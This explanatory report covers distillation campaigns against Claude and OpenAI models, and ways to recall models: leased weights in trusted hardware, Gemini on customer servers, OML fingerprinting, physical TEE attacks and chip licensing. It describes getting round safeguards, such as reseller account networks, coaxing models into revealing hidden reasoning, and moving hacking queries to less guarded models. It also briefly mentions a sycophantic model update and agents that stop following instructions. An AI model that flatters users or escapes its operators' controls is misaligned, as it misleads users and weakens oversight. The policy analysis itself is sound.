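On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

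Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had got around this through resellers that spread requests over many accounts, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Later counts were much higher. Lawfare described a letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges, made through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for five companies. The periods differ, so the last column gives the daily average for each.

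| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added. Not every exchange corresponds to one training example, either. During one ten-day stretch, for instance, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

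Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' output. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts. If Anthropic had shut down Claude during that time, the recall would have affected some of Moonshot's customers, who did not know they were using Claude.

The US government supported the accusations on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably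 knew about it.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would retaliate if the United States used the practice as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

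On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a separate campaign. Since early July, operators had been trying to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models write before answering. They had manipulated the models into reproducing it, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

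Large-scale distillation very likely took place, since two competing developers and three government agencies describe similar campaigns. The details are less certain. Anthropic identified the companies from its own records, such as account metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The agencies' advisory has at least one dating error, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025.

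The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how large a role distillation plays in Chinese AI as a whole. The published counts are not enough to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But Anthropic reported that the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus, a less capable line of Claude models. If the agencies are right, switching off Fable 5 again, as in June, would not affect whatever K3 had learned from it.

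### How much ability carries over

Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out while working towards an answer, but developers now often show users only a summary. To test how much difference this makes, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the first student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and the second 71.8%. Without the student model's score before distillation, these results do not show how much either one learned from Claude.

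OpenAI similarly found that in coding and defensive security, student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after some further training, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

Summaries may protect less than these tests suggest. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that outputs that are easy to get from closed models can improve a student model's reasoning as much as the hidden reasoning does.

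A student may gain abilities beyond the subjects the distiller asked about. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the saved exchanges contain little about either subject. The student learns to reason better in general and can apply that skill to subjects it learned about elsewhere. A developer that withdraws a model because it is too good at designing pathogens therefore can't assume that a student trained on the model's programming answers is harmless.

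According to Anthropic, the teacher's refusals and other safeguards mostly do not carry over to the student, because the student's developer has to build its own. However, the teacher's safeguards can keep a distiller from getting certain answers. Zhipu tried to collect Fable 5's answers on hacking but gave up because the model's safeguards interfered too much. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

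The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student model's abilities also depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can get and how much computing power it has for training. By contrast, someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities nobody has thought to test.

### Making distillation harder

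Developers can reduce what a distiller collects before a recall. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new measures had cut the data reaching distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and some newer models now detect and block attempts to extract their reasoning. OpenAI reported in November that, in its internal tests, attempts to recover protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

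These are large improvements, though each company measured its own defenses. Even a 99% cut may leave a determined distiller with plenty of data. Applied to all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, it would have left about 1.5 million, ten times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

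许 reports that the defenses also cost Anthropic meaningful revenue, because the distillers it turned away were paying customers, and that some legitimate developers had to change their software. O'Shei, a programmer, objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so hiding it could let a mistake continue until the agent has deleted something important.

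There is also little time to act once a model is public. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a distiller could have saved about 9 million exchanges in the roughly three days Fable 5 was public before the shutdown.

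### Answers already given

A distiller can train the student on saved exchanges after the teacher has been shut down. These exchanges are ordinary text files. At an assumed 10 kilobytes each, the 16 million that Anthropic counted in February would take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Some resellers record their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such conversations for training. A company could also buy and train on conversations with a model that its developer had withdrawn months earlier.

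Most people keep a model's answers simply because they remain useful without the model. A program that Fable 5 wrote on June 11 still ran on June 13, because code does not need the model that wrote it. A translated contract or a summary pasted into a report also remains usable. This usually benefits everyone, since customers would otherwise lose finished work along with the model.

A hosted model's answers remain after it is recalled, which is a problem when the answers themselves are harmful. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it could not undo any decision someone had already made on the model's bad advice. If a withdrawn model had often written insecure code, the flaws would stay in its customers' software. The developer could search its records and tell customers which code to check. But some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record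 of their conversations, so they would have to find the code themselves.

Discoveries are even harder to take back, because they can be very short. A person can remember the idea behind a new chemical process or explain it in an email. After Fable 5 was switched off, Amazon's researchers still had the exploit code it had written for them and still knew about the vulnerabilities it had found. If an attacker had found a new vulnerability in the same way, the software would still have needed fixing, whether or not the model was running.

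## Running weights on customers' machines under a renewable license

Some customers cannot use a hosted model. A bank may be unwilling to send its records to a developer's servers, and a military site may have no internet connection. Such customers want the weights on their own machines, but the developer would lose control of an ordinary copy as soon as it arrived, as Meta did with Llama. A licensed runtime is a compromise in which the weights sit on the customer's machine but run only while the developer permits it. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes a design for such a system, and Google sells one.

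### From encrypted weights to a working model

Encryption protects the weights in transit and in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The owner of an ordinary machine could then copy them from its memory. Hackers got keys out of disc-playing programs on PCs in much the same way.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that makes this much harder. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system and its administrator never receive. The hardware also detects tampering with this memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). On Nvidia's recent chips, the protection extends to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's calculations, and to the links between them. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, debugging tools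 that could expose a program's activity do not work inside a TEE.

The developer also needs to know that the machine requesting the key has a TEE and is running approved software in it. The processor proves this through remote attestation, in which it sends a signed report of what it has loaded. The developer can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer.

The first six steps below simplify the process in Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. The seventh adds a lease.

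1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them, and decides which software, hardware and settings may receive the key.
2. The customer installs the encrypted files and starts the software inside the TEE.
3. The developer's key server sends the machine a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number and a fingerprint of the loaded software. The number is new each time, so an old report will not work again.
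4. The key server compares the report with its list of approved values and checks that nobody has revoked the processor's certificate.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and begins to answer requests. The developer doesn't see the customer's prompts or the model's answers.
7. Before the lease expires, the software sends a fresh report and asks for a new one. Without it, the software erases the key and the decrypted weights from memory and stops.

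The developer recalls the model by refusing to renew the lease. Without step 7, a recall might take much longer. In the tests listed in Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a model whose key the developer has disabled fails to decrypt when the machine boots or the service starts. A server that is never restarted might therefore keep running a revoked model for months.

The developer could also send an order to stop immediately, which would work on any machine that received it. But Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* points out that whoever operates the machine can block its network access. A customer who wanted to keep the model could block the order this way, but that would also block the next renewal. The software needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back, or the lease would never run out.

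### How long the lease should last

Suppose each lease lasts for a time T, and the software normally gets a new one every r. When the developer decides to recall the model, a customer's last renewal may have been a moment ago or almost r ago, so the copy will run for between T − r and T longer.

If the license server breaks down, the same calculation applies to honest customers. Someone whose machine has just renewed can carry on for T. Someone whose machine was about to renew has only T − r, so that is all any customer can count on:

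- longest time a revoked copy can run = T
- longest outage that every customer will survive = T − r

With a 24-hour lease and hourly renewal, a revoked copy stops within 24 hours, and every customer can keep running through a 23-hour outage. After 23 and a half hours, about half of the machines will have stopped.

| Lease (T) | Renewal (r) | Revoked copy stops within | Every customer survives an outage of |
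|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | every hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 24 hours | every 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 year | every month | 1 year | 11 months |
| 1 year | every 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| 1 year | every year | 1 year | no guaranteed time |

Frequent renewal helps honest customers without slowing a recall, and it puts little load on the server. Ten thousand machines renewing every hour would send fewer than three requests a second. But however often machines renew, an honest customer who loses the network cannot keep running for longer than a revoked copy could. The software has no way to distinguish someone who unplugged the network to escape a recall from someone whose cable was cut by a builder, so it has to apply the same time limit to both.

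At an air-gapped site, which has no connection to outside networks, staff would have to carry each new license in, for example as a signed file on a drive. If they could do this only rarely, the site might need a license that lasts a year, and a recall could then take up to a year to take full effect. If such a site had renewed its license for Claude Fable 5 the day before the US order in June 2026, it could have used the model throughout the eighteen-day shutdown. With 24-hour licenses, every copy would have stopped within about a day of the order.

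More frequent deliveries would shorten the wait. With a four-week lease and a courier every week, a recall would take at most four weeks, and the site could manage for three weeks without a delivery. The license could also cap the number of tokens the model generates. A site that generates 10 million tokens a day would need an allowance of 3.65 billion for the year. A thief who generated tokens ten times as fast on the same machine would use up a full year's allowance in about five weeks. The cap limits the total harm a revoked copy can do, but it doesn't prevent harm on the first day.

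Customers also risk the developer closing its license server, as Microsoft did with its e-books. They could ask for a contract under which another company would take over the server, but that company could then recall the model.

### Gemini on customers' own servers

Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on the customer's premises, through its Google Distributed Cloud product line. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2025 that early customers wanted to use AI while meeting local compliance standards. The customer buys and maintains the server, and Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.

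The server has to be a particular Dell machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. According to Google Cloud's technical documentation, the customer gives Google the machine's service tag, and a Google technician then visits to install the software. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which protects the weights from the customer's administrators. Prompts and answers stay on the customer's network.

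The server also exchanges a regular "heartbeat" signal with Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the protected software shuts down until the heartbeat resumes. This is in effect a half-hour lease. The documentation describes the rule as a response to lost connections and does not discuss recall. But Google could presumably recall the model from one customer by refusing the heartbeat from that customer's server, or from every customer by refusing all heartbeats. Either would be faster than the shutdown of Fable 5, which took about five hours.

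The drawback is that a customer who owns the server still loses the model when the internet fails for more than half an hour. The arrangement also does little for Europeans worried about an American kill switch, because the model would need an American company's approval every half hour even though their data would stay in Europe.

Google's partner Cirrascale, a San Diego cloud company, offers a version for customers who cannot accept this. It advertises Gemini in both connected and fully air-gapped forms. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the decrypted model exists only in memory that is erased when the air-gapped server loses power. If the server detects tampering, it shuts down and records a violation, and the customer has to send it back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

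To get a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly connects the server to Google over a private link, or Cirrascale swaps it for another machine. Driggers did not mention a license that expires. If there is none, an air-gapped server might keep running a recalled model for as long as it had power, and Google would need the customer's cooperation to get the server back. The tether would protect the weights against copying, but Google could not use it to stop the model from running.

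Because the customer has the machine, both forms depend on Intel's and Nvidia's protections working. The connected form also depends on Google's attestation service staying online. Similar products are appearing elsewhere. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists one from Dell and SpaceXAI that protects proprietary weights on customers' premises.

### OML and permission for each answer

Google relies on approved hardware to control its weights. A research proposal called OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal) would instead build the need for permission into the model, so that anyone could download it and run it on a machine of their choice. A "loyal" model gives useful answers only when its owner permits them.

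*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal version in which the user's computer turns each prompt into a short code and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it returns a token that works only for that prompt. The model answers normally if it receives the prompt with a valid token, and produces poor or useless output otherwise. A recall or a failure of the owner's server would therefore take effect at the next prompt.

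The user has the whole model. In the simplest design, a check in front of the model would run it only if the token is valid, but an attacker could find that check and delete it. OML therefore needs a check so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would cost about as much as training a new model.

Cheng and colleagues examine several ways to do this. A developer can scramble the program to hide the check, which hardly slows the model but offers no proven protection against a determined attacker. A more secure method is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The user would run the model but get an encrypted answer that only the owner could unlock. The encryption makes calculations roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that now takes five seconds would take between 83 minutes and almost six days.

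The OML paper also considered TEEs but judged them unsuitable for models with billions of parameters, because the necessary GPUs were not yet on the market. Google's product now runs such models in TEEs, but it requires approved hardware and so gives up much of the openness that OML was meant to provide.

Even an unbreakable check would not be enough. Cheng and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions can always reconstruct what the model does, in an idealized form of distillation. In their simplified setting, the number of answers needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the attacker will accept in the copy, so halving ε takes about four times as many answers. To prevent this, an owner would have to limit how many answers each customer could get, which would make it hard to sell a useful product.

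OML 1.0, the version that was built, is designed to detect unauthorized use but does not stop an unauthorized copy from running. It trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, called fingerprints. A company that offers the model to the public deposits money as collateral and promises to get permission for every use. Inspectors send the company's model the secret questions. If the model gives a secret response and the company has no record of permission for that use, the company loses collateral.

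Suppose a company fails to report a share α of its requests, and inspectors ask n secret questions. The chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If the company hides a tenth of its requests, asking 50 questions will catch it about 99.5% of the time. In tests on a model with about 7 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues could add around a thousand fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. When they added up to 2,000, at least about half survived further training on ordinary data.

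This could help an owner collect fees from public services. It would work for a recall only if the holder cared about the deposit and let inspectors ask questions. A criminal group running the model privately would do neither, and refusing it permission would not affect its copy.

*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), by three of the OML researchers, proposes that a community should own such models and approve their use. That would prevent a single company from recalling a model for commercial reasons. The community would need a way to decide quickly in an emergency, when many of its members might depend on the model.

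### How much the protection slows a model

A licensed runtime has to encrypt data as it moves between chips, which takes time. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput (work completed in a given time) on Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported larger delays for individual requests on the same chip. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

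| Study | Chip | What it measured | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Throughput | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | Delay, Mistral-7B | about 21% |
| Same | H100 | Delay, Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 27–30% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Throughput, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| Same | B200 | Throughput, standard software | 30–40% |
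| Same | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The results differ partly because some measure delay and others measure throughput, but software also has a large effect. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test, a program sent about 181 instructions for every step of the calculation, and protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded a step's instructions in advance and sent them as a unit, protection made the step take only 4% longer.

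The overhead also depends on the size of the job. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on the H200 it was high for short prompts in small batches and fell as prompts and batches grew, because the GPU then spent more of its time calculating.

A customer that would otherwise need 100 servers would need about 103 with a 3% loss of throughput, and 143 with a 30% loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in the lower figure, but they explain how they got it and also report the bad results. The loss of speed is probably a minor obstacle for a customer with skilled engineers, but a serious one for a customer that installs the standard software without adjusting it.

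### When the attacker owns the machine

TEEs were widely adopted because they let companies use cloud servers without trusting the cloud provider's staff. Those staff work under supervision, in buildings with guards and cameras. But a customer with a licensed runtime keeps the machine in its own building, where its employees can open the hardware in private and take as long as they like.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published a physical attack called TEE.fail. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack was cheap, fairly simple, and defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs access to the hardware and control of the operating system, and a customer who owns the machine has both. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* stresses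 that many industries rely on these three companies' products.

The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. Nvidia's threat model also excludes them, along with side channels, which are indirect signs, such as timing, that can reveal what a protected program is doing. *TDXRay* (2026) notes that most deployments do not account for side channels and leave them to application developers, who lack practical tools to deal with them.

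Outsiders also find it hard to look for further weaknesses because Nvidia has not published full specifications for its system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) therefore pieces together how the system works from scattered sources.

An attacker who extracts the decrypted weights once has an ordinary file that runs without a lease. The developer can stop trusting the compromised processor, as AACS LA did with leaked player keys, but revoking trust only keeps future versions from that processor. In Felten's model of the disc contest, the studios could start afresh with their next films. A developer can also protect its next model better, but the extracted one may remain dangerous for years.

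More customers mean more chances for someone to extract the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each site independently has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights. The chance that at least one of n sites loses them in a year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten sites, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. In practice the sites would not be independent, because a method that works on one server will usually work on others of the same type.

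A licensed runtime still prevents many simpler leaks. The customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model would have had only an encrypted file to post. An attacker needs equipment, skill and a willingness to break a contract that the customer may value. Developers can make an attack harder still by placing the machine with a third party, such as Cirrascale, that keeps the customer's staff away from the hardware.

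Developers can also choose which models to send out. Google's documentation for the connected product lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model first released in 2025. Losing control of its weights would matter much less than losing control of those of Google's best model. For a model that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands, even a 1% yearly risk of that at a single site may be too much.

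### Licenses built into AI chips

Another approach is to tether the computer. A license built into an AI chip would let the chip run for a limited time or a limited number of calculations, whatever model its owner was running.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version called offline licensing. The license is a cryptographic key that lets a chip do a set amount of computation. The chip then shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another license. The chip does not have to be online, since someone can deliver the license by hand.

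On a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, a license for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations would last 30 days at full speed or 60 days at half speed. A smuggler who bought the chip after ten days of full-speed use could run it at that speed for 20 more days. Choosing a license size involves the same compromise as choosing the length of a lease, because a larger license gives honest operators more time to get the next one but also gives smugglers more use of a stolen chip.

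Two American think tanks published proposals of this kind in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in *Secure, Governable Chips*, suggested giving each AI chip a security module that could block the chip from working without an up-to-date license. RAND, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, examined offline licensing and the "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. That would make it harder to combine chips from many small purchases into one large supercomputer.

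Existing chips might be able to use a simpler version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design that manufacturers could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. The chip would need to block unofficial firmware and any return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Otherwise, an owner could remove the license check or erase the record that a license had been used up. Petrie thought chips with these features might support licensing within a year. But owners could decline the update, so the method works best on chips that the manufacturer hasn't shipped yet.

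Petrie also argues that governments might allow the export of licensed chips to customers who could not otherwise buy them, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to accept the idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that AI chips should need periodic authorization, says such measures are not meant to be perfectly secure, but would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. A few failures matter less for chips than for weights, because anyone can copy weights once they have been extracted, while each chip has to be unlocked separately. A cheap method that worked on every chip of the same design would weaken that advantage.

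### Nvidia's objections and the bills in Congress

Nvidia opposes any remote means of disabling its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that hackers or hostile governments could learn to use a built-in kill switch and shut down chips that hospitals and power grids might depend on. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

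This argument is serious because a stolen master key for issuing licenses, or a long failure of the license server, could affect every chip of a given type. That would do much more damage than a developer mistakenly recalling one model. The argument applies less to a chip that slows down when its license expires and cannot receive a shutdown command, but customers would still depend on whoever issued the licenses.

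Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could disable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, warns in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips. Nvidia's own design for licensed runtimes does let a model developer stop a model on a customer's machine by remotely withholding a key, but the customer agrees to this for one product and can still use the chips for others.

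The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. It covers data center chips but not consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the requirement would start within a year of enactment, and regular audits at the customer's site could satisfy it without any change to the chip (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

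The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the text it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which would leave manufacturers free to add one. An earlier version would also have had government departments study further mechanisms, including ones that slow or disable a chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Critics could reasonably see such a study as a first step. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House defense bill in June also begins with a study, but of ways to verify that nobody has illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

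By July, the Senate was preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to its annual defense bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export bills. The best known of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress was expected to release the final text within days.

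None of this would create a licensing system for chips. A location check can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but someone still has to retrieve it.

### Whether a chip could stop one particular model

A simple chip license that counts operations could not be used to block one model selectively. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and a chip does the same kind of arithmetic for a weather forecast or another model. Refusing to renew the license would therefore stop everything else on the machine too, much as Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate stopped Facebook's lunch app for employees.

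A manufacturer could give each chip a list of banned models, identified by a fingerprint of their weights. But the holder of an untethered copy could evade the list by changing the weights slightly, for instance by rounding some of them. The fingerprint would no longer match, though the model would behave almost exactly as before.

It would be more effective to make chips run only approved models, as iPhones run only apps with a valid signature. A developer could then recall a model by withdrawing its approval, even if someone had extracted the weights. But researchers would need approval each time they trained a model, and companies each time they adapted one. Whoever granted the approvals would control much of the world's computing. Older chips without the restriction would also still run any model until they wore out.

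A chip license could still help against a known holder of stolen weights, since offering a large model to many users takes a lot of GPUs. If those chips depended on renewable licenses, the issuer could refuse to renew them for an organization caught running the weights. The refusal would also stop the organization's other work on those chips, which might be acceptable for a criminal group but not for a hospital whose employee had misused its servers. The issuer would also have to know which chips to refuse, and it might never notice someone running the model quietly in a private data center.
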